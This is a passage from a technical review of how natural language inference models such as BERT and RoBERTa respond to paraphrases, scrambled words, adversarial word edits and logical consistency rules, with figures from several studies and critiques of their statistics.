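When rewrites changed a model's entailment or contradiction label on MultiNLI, the new label was the opposite one in only about a quarter of cases. In the rest it was neutral, which is a smaller mistake. Rewrites changed an entailment label for 13.4% of pairs but turned it into a contradiction for only 2.8%. For contradictions, the figures were 11.2% and 3.7%. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude from the MultiNLI figures that about half of the changes go to the opposite label, but this is an overstatement because most of the strict rate comes from pairs that were originally neutral.

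### Whether the rewrites are equivalent

Two annotators checked 100 rewrites from across the datasets and judged 99 of them equivalent to the originals, but a sample this small cannot rule out a fault rate as high as 5% among all rewrites. With five rewrites per pair, that rate could affect more than a fifth of the pairs. Faulty rewrites are also probably more common among those that changed the model's verdict, so checking only those would have been more informative.

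However, the filter makes a flip inconsistent even if the annotators were wrong. Take the premise "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" and suppose that a model gives these verdicts:

- The premise entails "Sweat built up upon his face".
- "Sweat built up upon his face" entails "The sweat had built up on his face".
- The premise does not entail "The sweat had built up on his face".

Entailment is transitive, so if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. The first two verdicts therefore imply that the premise entails the rewrite, which contradicts the third. At least one of the three must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the official label of any pair. The argument holds even if the two sentences about sweat aren't truly equivalent, because the model judged that the original entails the rewrite.

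Similar reasoning applies to contradicted and neutral hypotheses, though it sometimes depends on the other half of the filter. Researchers also test transitivity and several other consistency rules directly, without paraphrases.

However, the filter removes rewrites that the model fails to recognise as equivalent, which are probably the ones most likely to mislead it. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) criticise it as extremely stringent for this reason in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* Each model is also tested on its own set of rewrites, and the test is easier for a model that rejects the difficult ones, so small differences between models' fooling rates don't mean much.

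### At least one of five

A pair counts as fooled if at least one of its five rewrites changes the model's verdict. The published fooling rate of 12.9% therefore fits any average flip rate per rewrite from about 2.6% (12.9% / 5), if every fooled pair had exactly one flip, to 12.9%, if every fooled pair had five.

If each rewrite had the same independent chance f of flipping the verdict, then 1 − (1 − f)⁵ = 0.129, so f would be about 2.7%. With twenty rewrites instead of five, the same f would give a fooling rate of 42%. Some pairs are surely more fragile than others, which would put the average chance per rewrite somewhat above 2.7%. A fooling rate therefore only makes sense alongside the number of attempts. It is a better guide to how many verdicts are fragile than to how often a typical paraphrase causes an error.

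### Correct guesses

On ANLI, keeping only the pairs a model judges correctly doesn't reliably select pairs it can judge. Average accuracies in the second and third rounds are 31.6% and 33.0%, about what a system would get by picking one of the three labels at random, so many of the correct answers must be lucky. Arakelyan and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that a changed verdict was probably an "inconsistent guess" in the first place. A flip then shows that the model never had a good basis for its answer, which its accuracy had already suggested.

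The models seem to make these guesses by a fairly stable method that is unrelated to the right answer on ANLI. A system that chose labels at random each time would change at least one of five verdicts on 99.6% of pairs, but the models did so on fewer than half.

Lucky guesses also inflate the paper's average outside MultiNLI, which is 23.7%. That average weights SNLI and each round of ANLI by their full size, including the pairs the models got wrong and the test discarded. Weighting by only the pairs the test kept gives about 20%. The rates on MultiNLI and SNLI are much better evidence, since lucky guesses can make up only a small part of the correct answers there.

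### Size, distillation and confidence

Larger models were only slightly more stable. The relaxed fooling rates of the base, large and extra-large versions of DeBERTa were 13.8%, 11.5% and 11.5% on MultiNLI, and 17.0%, 13.4% and 14.7% on SNLI. Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that training data matters as well as size, but all their models were trained on the same corpus, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of training data.

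Distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, had a clearer effect. DistilBART's accuracy is only about three points below BART's on MultiNLI and SNLI, but its fooling rate was 16.8% on MultiNLI, compared with BART's 12.4%, and 23.7% on SNLI, compared with 15.5%. Standard accuracy scores would mostly not show this difference. The paper reports an average increase of 18.4%, which can't be in percentage points because the gaps on the five datasets range from about 1 to 9 points.

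The models were usually less confident when they changed their verdict. Arakelyan and colleagues measured confidence by the standard deviation of the three label probabilities, which is 0.471 when one label has all the probability and 0 when all three are equally likely. It was about 0.1 lower for rewrites that changed the verdict. This fits the idea that many changes occur when two labels have similar probabilities, so that a small change of wording can reverse their order.

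The researchers turned the sentences into vectors and found that the rewrites which changed a model's verdict were almost the same distance from their originals as those that didn't. Distribution shift could still play a part, but the models weren't failing only on the loosest paraphrases.

### How often one rewording causes an error

Tests that use one rewrite at a time give a more direct estimate. In *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models*, Verma, Lal and colleagues (2023) built the PaRTE set from RTE1, RTE2 and RTE3, which are older public competitions in textual entailment. A language model paraphrased the premises and hypotheses, and the researchers dropped any paraphrase that shared too many words with the original. Crowdworkers then checked grammar and meaning. Finally, the researchers read the surviving pairs and removed 52 where the new wording might have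 changed the label, leaving 1,126.

These competitions use only two labels, entailed and not entailed. The models had trained on MultiNLI, so the news-like text differed somewhat from their training data. Predictions changed on 8.0% of the reworded pairs for RoBERTa, 9.5% for BERT, and 15.3% for a simple model that averages word vectors.

Rewording hardly changed accuracy, because flips from right to wrong roughly cancelled flips from wrong to right. RoBERTa fell from 83.8% to 82.6%, and BERT rose from 72.1% to 72.6%. Comparing only these scores would miss the effect of wording on individual predictions.

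Verma and colleagues also separated the pairs by whether the original verdict was correct. RoBERTa changed 5.5% of its correct verdicts and 20.9% of its incorrect ones. This supports the view that verdicts that change under rewording often had a weak basis, and that most correct verdicts are fairly stable. Verdicts changed more often when both sentences were reworded. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3 changed their verdicts on 12% to 14% of those pairs, though there were only 122 of them.

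Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025), in *MERGE*, tried to make the changes as easy as possible for models by replacing a word that appears in both the premise and the hypothesis with the same new word in each. For example, "A girl is running outside" entails "A girl is outside", and the inference still holds with "boy" in both places. The new sentences describe a different person, so they aren't equivalent to the old ones, but the relation between premise and hypothesis is the same. The researchers accepted a replacement only if a language model rated it at least as probable in the sentence as the original word. The new sentences were therefore no stranger than the old ones, and they kept the length, grammar and word overlap that shortcuts depend on.

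When a model judged the original pair correctly, it also judged 97% of the variants correctly. Zgreabăn and colleagues still conclude that the models generalise poorly. They counted a pair as correct only if the model judged a minimum share of its variants correctly, and most models matched their original accuracy only when that minimum was about half.

But a stricter minimum lowers the score of any imperfect model. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each variant would make at least one mistake on 46% of pairs with twenty variants. The 97% figure is easier to interpret and agrees quite well with the other tests. A single small edit seems to overturn roughly 3% to 6% of a good model's correct verdicts.

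A model can change its judgment of some reworded pairs and still score 90% on a benchmark, but these changes matter when the model is used to score other systems' output. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) studied six automatic scorers that rate whether a summary agrees with its source, some of which use entailment models. GPT-4o altered the summaries in seven ways that should not have introduced factual errors, such as replacing words with synonyms or rephrasing a statement as a logically equivalent negation. All six scorers changed their ratings to some extent, and the two that apply entailment models directly shifted moderately. The most stable scorer, MiniCheck, had trouble mainly with the equivalent negations, especially in legal texts.

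Some rewording failures clearly come from unfamiliar input. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) tested fine-tuned models on text with emoji in place of words and reports that RoBERTa fell from 93.1% to 85.1% on SNLI but only from 90.6% to 89.8% on MultiNLI. It attributes the larger drop to SNLI's captions, which are so narrow that one replaced word can carry much of the content. A model that has seen few emoji can fail on them without any weakness in reasoning. Unfamiliar input is a less plausible explanation when the failure follows a tense change in a sentence about sweat.

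### How much of the error is due to wording

Srikanth and colleagues devised a measure that distinguishes between two ways a model could score 80% on a test. The model might solve four-fifths of the problems however they are worded and fail the rest under any wording, or it might solve every problem in four wordings out of five.

They collect several paraphrases of each problem and call the group a bucket. Let θ be the share of paraphrases in a bucket that the model gets right. The paraphrastic consistency, P_C, is the probability that two random paraphrases of the same problem are either both right or both wrong:

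P_C = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

E means the average over buckets. Accuracy is 80% in both cases above. In the first, θ is 1 for four-fifths of the buckets and 0 for the others, so P_C is 1. In the second, θ is 0.8 for every bucket, so P_C is 1 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The quantity E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variation in correctness within buckets, which can only come from wording. If overall accuracy is A, the total variation is A(1 − A). The share due to wording is therefore:

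(1 − P_C) / (2A(1 − A))

It is 0% in the first case and 100% in the second.

Their data set has 1,000 problems with 7,782 paraphrases written by people. The problems are of two types, both related to ordinary NLI. In one, the model decides whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and in the other it picks the better of two explanations for a pair of events. Calculated from the published accuracy and P_C, RoBERTa's share due to wording is about 38% on three of the four parts of the data and 45% on the fourth. On the part based on SNLI, for example, its accuracy on paraphrases was 84.6% and its P_C was 90.1%. DeBERTa scored higher than RoBERTa on all four original test sets, but its share due to wording was also higher, at 43% to 58%.

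These percentages probably overstate the effect of pure rewording, because the paraphrases only have to preserve the answer. Srikanth and colleagues accept "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount", although a discount need not be 10% or involve a coupon. A model that changes its answer when one sentence replaces the other has not necessarily broken the principle of substitution.

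On the other hand, tests with machine-written paraphrases may be too easy. RoBERTa was more consistent on machine paraphrases than on human ones in three of the four parts. The human versions differed more from the originals in both vocabulary and grammar. This suggests that human rewording would produce higher rates of inconsistency than Flan-T5's rewrites did, and that larger departures from the training style make the model less consistent.

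Shortcuts in the reworded sentence don't seem to explain the inconsistency, because RoBERTa was also inconsistent on problems with no obvious shortcut. Srikanth and colleagues trained a model on the reworded sentence alone and used it to find problems where a surface feature probably reveals the answer. On the part based on SNLI, RoBERTa's P_C was 91.4% for those problems and 84.0% for the rest. The two groups differed by less than three percentage points on the other two parts they tested this way.

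Consistency rose with the amount of text RoBERTa was pretrained on, fastest between one million and 100 million word pieces, but fell with training on the task itself. After a small number of examples, the models gave nearly every problem the same answer, which made them consistent but useless. As they learned to distinguish problems, they also began to give different answers to paraphrases that should have had the same answer. A high P_C is therefore not very informative unless accuracy is also high.

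### Edits guided by natural logic

A model can also pass a rewording test because it changes its verdict too rarely. Testing for this requires edits that change the correct label. NatLogAttack, a program by Zheng and Zhu, makes both these edits and ones that preserve the label. It uses a parser to work out how each position in the hypothesis affects inference, then looks in WordNet for words with the right relation to the original. It can also insert or delete modifiers. A language model ranks the results by fluency, and the program tries them on the model under test until one produces the wrong verdict or it has made 500 attempts.

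On MultiNLI, BERT and RoBERTa both failed at a rate of 39.7% on edits meant to preserve the label, counting only cases where most human judges agreed that the label was still correct. This rate isn't comparable with a fooling rate based on five paraphrases, because the program searches for a weakness and many of its edits change the meaning. But the high number of permitted attempts may matter less than it seems, since half of the successful searches on SNLI needed fewer than twelve attempts.

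Human checking is important here because rewording a sentence can change whether the premise entails it. Zheng and Zhu compared their program with five others that choose replacement words by similarity. One changed "Betty lives in Germany" to "Betty dies in Germany" and treated it as still entailed by the premise "Betty lives in Berlin". Without human judges, a model that correctly rejected the new pair would have looked fragile.

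Some of NatLogAttack's own edits are also odd. One changed "A goose is a water bird" to "A goose is a chordate", and another changed "The purple alien did not throw tennis balls" to a sentence about throwing them "on her cellphone". The labels are right, but a model might fail on the first because it has rarely seen "chordate" and on the second because the sentence is bizarre. The success rate for such edits therefore combines errors of logic with errors caused by unfamiliar words or strange situations.

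The edits that change the label are often simpler. For the premise "She's wearing a nice big hat", the program changed the hypothesis to "She's wearing a nice straw hat". The correct label became neutral, but RoBERTa still predicted entailment. Edits from entailment to neutral had a success rate of 56.8% against RoBERTa on SNLI and 50.7% on MultiNLI, and successful edits took fewer than five attempts on average. RoBERTa also predicted contradiction for "It is not true that nobody is working" when the premise described two men at work. It may have reacted to the negative words without combining them.

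Zheng and Zhu suggest that the models memorise surface features associated with the original label and keep predicting that label while most of the words stay the same. This would account for both results, since a synonym or a new modifier can disturb the features without changing the meaning, and a small but important change can leave most of them intact.

### Verdicts that survive scrambled words

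Scrambling the words of both sentences is a more extreme version of the same test. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) reordered each sentence so that no word stayed in its original position, and made 100 such versions of every pair. One premise became "restaurants and use feet of fashionable lie the in Boats within bars daily". Such a string has no clear meaning, so it arguably entails nothing. A good model might answer "neutral" or give all three labels equal probability.

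RoBERTa correctly labeled at least one of 100 scrambled versions for 98.7% of MultiNLI pairs, compared with an accuracy of 90.6% on the normal sentences. This is the best-known result of "UnNatural Language Inference", but it is weak evidence, because a system that guessed at random would almost certainly get at least one version right.

When RoBERTa had judged the normal pair correctly, it gave the correct label to an average of 70.7% of the scrambled versions, usually with high confidence. A model that ignored word order completely would have scored 100%, so RoBERTa used word order to some extent, but most of its verdicts didn't depend on it.

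Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts to label 200 scrambled pairs, and the experts got 58.1% and 37.8% right. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but only because the researchers had chosen scrambled versions that it labelled correctly. The results show that people find the task hard, but not how much better RoBERTa would do than the experts on a random selection.

A network that gives the same answer after a sentence is scrambled may still use structure in normal sentences. The words "boats", "close", "bars" and "restaurants" fit together in only a few sensible ways, so a network might partly recover the original order. The results give some support to this. RoBERTa and the other transformer models accepted a scrambled sentence more often when its words had neighbours of the usual grammatical types, but older networks did not.

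The insensitivity is also easy to remove. Sinha and colleagues retrained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about scrambled pairs. The share of MultiNLI pairs with at least one correctly labelled scramble fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%. The remaining third is probably there because the network gave nearly every scrambled pair the same label, which was right for a third of them. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) instead adds a label for invalid input. Networks trained with this label on MultiNLI also detected scrambled sentences in ANLI. So the architecture can register word order, but ordinary NLI training does little to encourage this.

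A network that accepts scrambled sentences may also accept garbled paraphrases, so the two-way filter could let them through. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) still uses such a filter to check that rewrites are equivalent, but it warns that entailment models can give high scores to ungrammatical text and checks the naturalness of each sentence separately.

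Recent language models show the same tolerance, but to a lesser degree. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) scrambled sentences and deleted whole classes of words, then measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. With nouns deleted, fine-tuned RoBERTa models kept 72% of that advantage on MultiNLI and 24% on ANLI. The seven language models that answered without first reasoning kept 36% to 70% on MultiNLI and 14% to 29% on ANLI. With the words scrambled, the four open models among those seven kept 32% to 52% on MultiNLI and at most 27% on any round of ANLI.

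The test data probably caused such different results from the same models. The models might have memorised MultiNLI, which has been public for years, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote 368 new pairs using text from after September 1, 2026. Some imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known giveaways, such as negative words in contradictions. When nouns were removed, all eight language models in the study kept more of their advantage on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the others, although they could not have seen any of these pairs before. With no words removed, the models correctly labelled 93% to 98% of the pairs without these giveaways, so they could evidently draw the inferences without a shortcut, even though MultiNLI often didn't require them to.

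## Tests of consistency across related sentence pairs

Rewording tests compare a model's predictions on two versions of the same sentence pair, but logic also constrains its predictions across pairs with different meanings. For example, "The girl plays with a red ball" entails "The girl plays with a ball", which entails "The girl plays", so the first sentence must also entail the third. Researchers can detect when a model violates this kind of rule without knowing the correct labels, so they can run such tests on any amount of unlabelled text.

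### Rules for the three labels

The consistency rules follow from the truth conditions that define the labels. In the table, the a-situations are the situations where sentence a is true.

| Rule | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| a entails a | Every situation where a is true is one where a is true |
| If a contradicts b, then b contradicts a | "No situation makes both true" is the same claim in either order |
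| If a entails b and b entails c, then a entails c | The a-situations are all b-situations, which are all c-situations |
| If a entails b and b contradicts c, then a contradicts c | The a-situations are all b-situations, and c is false in all of those |
| If a is neutral to b and b entails c, then a does not contradict c | Some situation makes a and b true, and c is true there too |
| If a is neutral to b and b contradicts c, then a does not entail c | Some situation makes a and b true, and c is false there |

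Minervini and Riedel's *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (2018) used the first three rules in the table and two more: b does not contradict a if a entails b, and b does not contradict a if a is neutral to b. When every pair gets exactly one label, these two rules together are equivalent to the symmetry of contradiction. Li, Gupta and colleagues' *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) used symmetry and the last four rules. Similar rules are still used to test language models. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) includes transitivity among the tests it generates from databases of facts.

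When a model's predictions break a consistency rule, the violation does not show which prediction is wrong. In one of Minervini and Riedel's examples, a network predicted that "A boy is drinking out of a water fountain shaped like a woman" entails "A male is getting a drink of water", and that this entails "A man is getting a drink of water". It also predicted that the first sentence does not entail the third. That prediction was correct, because a boy isn't a man, and the mistake was predicting that the second sentence entails the third.

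Obeying the consistency rules is by itself weak evidence that a model can judge inferences correctly, because a program that answered "neutral" to every pair would break only the rule that a sentence entails itself.

### How often networks break the rules

Minervini and Riedel trained three networks on SNLI, DAM (the Decomposable Attention model), ESIM and cBiLSTM, and ran them on its 549,367 training pairs with the sentences in both orders. Yanaka and colleagues also tested the DAM and ESIM designs on MED. cBiLSTM reads one sentence after the other. The first four rows show how often each network violated a rule, as a percentage of the cases where the rule applied. The last row combines the three rows above it into the share of all pairs that a network called a contradiction in only one order.

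| Violation | cBiLSTM | DAM | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence does not entail itself | 23.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction, but not in reverse | 46.2 | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| Entailment, but contradiction in reverse | 12.3 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Neutral, but contradiction in reverse | 18.9 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Any of the last three, among all pairs | 25.2 | 12.7 | 7.5 |

Some violations were about as severe as possible. For "Man sitting at a computer" and "The man is not outside running", DAM predicted entailment in one order and contradiction in the other, each with a probability of about 1.

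The networks had trained on these pairs, but only in the original order. In SNLI the hypothesis is usually shorter and less specific than the premise, so a reversed pair looks unlike most of the training data. Minervini and Riedel noticed that inconsistencies often occurred when the two sentences differed in length, and that DAM tended to predict entailment when the premise was longer than the hypothesis. BERT relied on the same shortcut when hypotheses added or dropped "and" and "or".

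Li and colleagues tested BERT on 100,000 triples of captions from MS COCO, another collection of photos, after fine-tuning it on SNLI and MultiNLI. They picked the captions at random within a topic, so the triples had no labels. Their paper distinguishes two measures:

- The global violation rate is the share of all examples that break a rule.
- The conditional violation rate is the share of examples that break a rule among those where its "if" part holds, going by the network's own verdicts.

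The difference matters because most random captions give the rules nothing to apply to. For symmetry, the "if" part holds when the network predicts contradiction in at least one order. One training run gave these counts, with and without the penalties for inconsistency that Li and colleagues later added:

| Verdicts on the two orders of a pair | Ordinary BERT | BERT with penalties |
|---|---|---|
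| Contradiction in both | 10,712 | 4,025 |
| Contradiction in one only | 16,091 | 1,302 |
| Contradiction in neither | 73,197 | 94,673 |

For ordinary BERT, the global rate is 16,091 out of 100,000, or 16%, and the conditional rate is 16,091 out of 26,803, or 60%. When BERT predicts contradiction on one order of a pair, its verdict on the other order is inconsistent about 43% of the time. Li and colleagues give this chance as 60%, but that figure counts each pair with two contradiction verdicts once, when it should count twice, once for each order.

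An LSTM, an older type of network, did about as well as BERT on both symmetry and transitivity, although BERT is far more accurate on most language tasks. BERT broke the four transitivity rules at very different rates. When it labeled a as entailing b and b as contradicting c, it failed to label a as contradicting c in 49.6% of cases. The failure rate was 16.0% for chains of two entailments and about 9% for each of the two rules that start from a neutral label.

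The starting verdicts behind the 49.6% figure were often doubtful, so the figure may not reflect an inability to combine two facts. BERT predicted entailment for 21% of these pairs, whereas Li and colleagues expected random captions to be mostly neutral. If many of BERT's entailments were wrong, a correct third verdict would often break the rule, as it did with the boy at the fountain. The result shows that BERT's verdicts on random captions were unreliable, but it is weaker evidence of how BERT handles a chain when both starting verdicts are right.

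### Turning a rule into a training penalty

A network's predictions are probabilities, so researchers can measure how far it is from obeying a rule and train it to reduce the gap. Minervini and Riedel penalise a network when the "if" part of a rule is more probable than the "then" part:

penalty = max(0, p(if) − p(then))

When the "if" part has two conditions, p(if) is the smaller of their probabilities. If a network gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 for a sentence pair in one order and 0.3 in the other, the penalty for breaking symmetry is 0.6.

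Li and colleagues multiply the probabilities of joint conditions and take logarithms. Their penalty for symmetry is:

penalty = |log p(a contradicts b) − log p(b contradicts a)|

Li and colleagues' penalty depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. With natural logarithms, it is about 1.1 for 0.9 and 0.3 and also for 0.09 and 0.03, whereas Minervini and Riedel's penalty falls from 0.6 to 0.06. Li and colleagues' penalty therefore affects even pairs that the network would never label as contradictions. It was above zero for about 98% of reversed pairs during the first pass through the training data.

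This formula has the advantage of treating labels and rules alike. A labelled pair is a rule with no "if" part, whose "then" part is the annotator's label. The penalty for breaking it is −log p(label), the standard loss for training networks on labelled data. Li and colleagues add the penalties for symmetry and transitivity to this loss, each with its own weight.

Neither penalty indicates which prediction is wrong. If the probability of contradiction is 0.9 with the sentences in one order and 0.3 in the other, either raising the 0.3 or lowering the 0.9 reduces the penalty. A network can therefore become more consistent by predicting contradiction less often.

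### Results of training with penalties

Minervini and Riedel searched for sentences that made the penalty as large as possible. Their program took sentences from the corpus, then changed a word, or deleted or inserted a phrase. They used a language model to filter out results that were too unlike normal English. Training alternated between finding the worst violations and adjusting the network to reduce them.

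Minervini and Riedel report that violations fell drastically. Accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set hardly changed, rising from 86.3% to 86.4% for DAM and from 87.3% to 87.6% for ESIM. The gains were much larger on test sets made from the SNLI test pairs with the most inconsistent verdicts. Minervini and Riedel included each pair in both orders and labelled the reversed pairs by hand. On the 100 pairs where DAM had been least consistent, its accuracy rose from 47.4% to 83.3%.

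Choosing pairs on which DAM was inconsistent exaggerates this gain. A network that predicts contradiction in only one order must get at least one of the two orders wrong, so DAM's original score could hardly have been much above 50%. Pairs chosen for another network's inconsistency give a fairer comparison. DAM's score rose from 55.7% to 71.4% on ESIM's worst 100 pairs, and from 81.5% to 93.0% on cBiLSTM's. These gains are still large and suggest that the penalty corrected errors common to all three networks.

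Li and colleagues first added reversed copies of the labelled training pairs and penalized violations of symmetry. They then added 100,000 pairs and 100,000 triples of captions and penalized violations of symmetry and transitivity. The table gives percentages averaged over three training runs.

| Training of BERT | SNLI accuracy | MultiNLI accuracy | Symmetry, global | Symmetry, conditional | Transitivity, global | Transitivity, conditional |
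|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties, fine-tuned twice | 90.3 | 84.0 | 19.3 | 59.7 | 4.5 | 15.2 |
| Penalty on reversed training pairs | 90.3 | 84.1 | 6.2 | 28.1 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| All penalties | 90.2 | 84.2 | 1.1 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 |

Using reversed training pairs alone halved BERT's conditional violation rate for symmetry on captions from a different collection, so what BERT learned wasn't specific to the training sentences. Networks trained with all the penalties but only 1% of the labels violated symmetry on 7.8% of caption pairs, a lower rate than ordinary BERT trained with all the labels. Li and colleagues infer that labels don't teach consistency. The results support distribution shift as an explanation, because BERT satisfied symmetry much more often once training rewarded it.

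However, much of the improvement came from BERT making fewer predictions that met the "if" part of the rules. In the single run with the counts above, the number of pairs that BERT labeled a contradiction in only one order fell by a factor of about twelve. A factor of five came from BERT predicting contradiction for fewer pairs, and only the remaining factor of about 2.5 came from better agreement between the two orders. The number of pairs that BERT labeled neutral in both orders nearly doubled.

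The separate chain rules show this even more clearly:

| Rule | Global, before | Global, after | Conditional, before | Conditional, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment → entailment | 0.7 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 15.1 |
| Entailment, contradiction → contradiction | 1.8 | 0.2 | 49.6 | 46.5 |
| Neutral, entailment → not contradiction | 1.2 | 0.2 | 9.0 | 1.8 |
| Neutral, contradiction → not entailment | 1.0 | 0.1 | 9.3 | 4.8 |

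Training barely changed the conditional rates for the first two rules, which require BERT to reach a definite conclusion. Dividing the global rate by the conditional rate gives the share of triples for which the "if" part held. For the second rule, this share fell from about 3.6% to about 0.4%. BERT had mostly stopped making the pairs of verdicts that the rule applies to, but when it did make them, it still broke the rule nearly half the time. The overall conditional rate for transitivity fell from 15.2% to 4.2% mainly because the two rules with neutral verdicts apply more often and are easier to satisfy.

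Li and colleagues consider the shift towards neutral reasonable for random captions, but it may not be correct under SNLI's labelling standard. SNLI treats both sentences as descriptions of the same photo, so captions of unrelated scenes can contradict each other. Minervini and Riedel labelled "A man in a suit walks through a train station" and "Two boys ride skateboard" as a contradiction in both orders. The captions in Li and colleagues' test have no labels, so we can't tell how many of the new neutral predictions were right. Li and colleagues also found that giving the penalties more weight significantly reduced accuracy, especially on SNLI.

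### Which rules the labels justify

A network makes an error by breaking a rule only if the rule follows from what the labels mean. SNLI's instructions called for captions that are "definitely" true or false, which leaves some room for interpretation. *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) compares three readings of the labels. In the table, □ means "in every possible situation" and ◇ means "in at least one possible situation".

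| Reading | P entails H | P contradicts H | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | P → H | P → ¬H | never |
| Strict conditional | □(P → H) | □(P → ¬H) | neither of these |
| Strict conditional with a possible premise | ◇P and □(P → H) | ◇P and □(P → ¬H) | neither of these |

The material conditional P → H is false only when P is true and H is false, and P → ¬H is false only when P and H are both true. A neutral pair would need both conditionals to be false, so H would have to be true and false at once. If entailment and contradiction are read as these conditionals, no pair can be neutral, yet a third of SNLI pairs have that label.

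The strict conditional solves this by considering all possible situations, since H can be true in some situations where P is true and false in others. Under this reading, however, an impossible premise oddly both entails and contradicts every hypothesis, because a counterexample would need a situation where the premise is true. The third reading requires the premise to be possible, so a pair with an impossible premise is neutral.

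Contradiction is symmetric on the second reading but not on the third. On the third, P can contradict an impossible H, but H can't contradict P, because the impossible sentence would then be the premise. So on the third reading, "P contradicts H" implies only that H does not entail P.

### Testing the readings on a trained model

Blanck and colleagues tried to find out which reading a trained network follows. They trained a RoBERTa-based network on SNLI after replacing 75,000 of the training pairs with pairs written by a language model. For the test, they recombined sentences from existing pairs. Sentence a was always an SNLI caption, and b was a hypothesis that a crowdworker wrote for it. In the results below, a language model wrote c as a hypothesis for b. They kept only the combinations whose source pairs the network had labelled correctly.

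| Correct verdicts on the source pairs | What should follow | Obeyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| a entails b, b entails c | a entails c | 96.8 |
| a entails b, b contradicts c | a contradicts c | 98.3 |
| a neutral to b, b entails c | a does not contradict c | 97.0 |
| a neutral to b, b contradicts c | a does not entail c | 99.7 |
| a entails b | b does not contradict a | 97.6 |
| a neutral to b | b does not contradict a | 91.3 |
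| a contradicts b | b contradicts a | 79.5 |
| a entails b, b contradicts c | c contradicts a | 74.3 |

The network's verdicts followed most of the rules in over 95% of cases. The failure rate was only 1.7% for the rule that BERT broke half the time on random captions. The network probably did better partly because Blanck and colleagues' sentences resemble SNLI much more closely, and partly because the filter removed chains that started from a wrong verdict.

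Symmetry was the main exception. When the network correctly labelled a pair as a contradiction, it labelled the reversed pair a contradiction in 79.5% of cases, neutral in 20.1% and an entailment in 0.4%. Without the filter, the contradiction rate was 76.2%. Blanck and colleagues take this as evidence for the third reading, which requires only that the reversed pair isn't an entailment, as was the case 99.6% of the time. They add that their results can't fully separate the two readings.

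The comparison is uneven because the third reading's version of the rule allows both contradiction and neutral, while the second's allows only contradiction. Any network will therefore score at least as high on the third reading's version as on the second's.

A bigger problem is that the two readings differ only on impossible sentences. If P and H could each be true, the extra condition in the third reading is always met, so both readings give the same labels in both orders. Under the third reading, a neutral verdict on a reversed contradiction is therefore correct only if the original hypothesis was impossible. Crowdworkers wrote their contradictions as false descriptions of one photo, and nearly all of these would be true of some other photo. For example, "A dog is asleep" is false of a photo of a running dog but could be true of a photo of another dog. Most of the 20.1% of neutral verdicts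 need another explanation.

Blanck and colleagues read 50 pairs that the network judged contradictory in both orders and 50 that it judged neutral in reverse. In 25 of the second group, the reversed premise had a phrase such as "the man" and the hypothesis had "a man". Only 8 of the first group had this pattern.

Suppose the premise is "A man is asleep on a bench" and the hypothesis is "The man is running". "The man" refers to the sleeper, so the sentences contradict each other. If the sentences are swapped, the man who is running and the man asleep on the bench could be different people, so neutral is a sensible answer. This doesn't violate the rule that contradiction is symmetric, because "the man" no longer refers to the sleeper and the sentence therefore makes a different claim.

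If the two samples are typical, the network answered "neutral" to about 44% of the reversed pairs with this pattern and 13% of those without it. The second group also included seven pairs that could count as neutral in both orders, three with "not" in the premise, and one with an imperative premise. If none of these overlap, leaving them out would reduce the second group's rate to about 8%. These are rough estimates from samples of 50, but they suggest that more than half of the apparent failures of symmetry come from the data.

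Shortcuts in the hypothesis could account for some of the rest. A version of the network trained only on hypotheses still reached an F1 score of about 70 on SNLI, so many hypotheses can be labeled correctly without their premises. Blanck and colleagues also found that when a hypothesis from a source pair was reused as the hypothesis of a new pair, the network tended to give it the same label. This tendency would produce high scores on several rules without any reasoning about chains. For example, if c looks like a typical contradiction, the network will label it a contradiction of both b and a.

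Reversing the pair makes c the premise, which removes the clue. The network labeled the same two sentences a contradiction in 98.3% of cases when a was the premise, but in only 74.3% when c was. Blanck and colleagues had edited the examples in their prompt to discourage phrases like "the man" in c, so such back-references seem less likely to explain the drop.

### Symmetry in other tests

If networks learned a particular reading of SNLI's labels by training on it, similar networks should be about equally symmetric. In *BECEL*, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022) reversed the same 3,237 contradictions from SNLI's test set. The predicted label changed on 9.3% of them for RoBERTa-base and 9.7% for RoBERTa-large, compared with at least 19% for Blanck and colleagues' RoBERTa network. When Blanck and colleagues trained their network with added pairs from a different language model, the share of its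 correct contradictions that were symmetric rose from 79.5% to 87.3%. Chance differences between training runs may account for some of this variation, but a result that varies so much among versions of RoBERTa is weak evidence about what SNLI's labels mean.

The transitivity test in BECEL relies on an invalid rule. Li and colleagues' rules apply only when one sentence is the hypothesis of one pair and the premise of another, but SNLI's pairs share only premises. Jang and colleagues therefore rearranged the rules to get "if a entails b and a contradicts c, then b contradicts c". However, "A man is asleep in the park" entails "A man is in the park" and contradicts "The man is jogging", yet a man in the park may be jogging. It follows only that b does not entail c.

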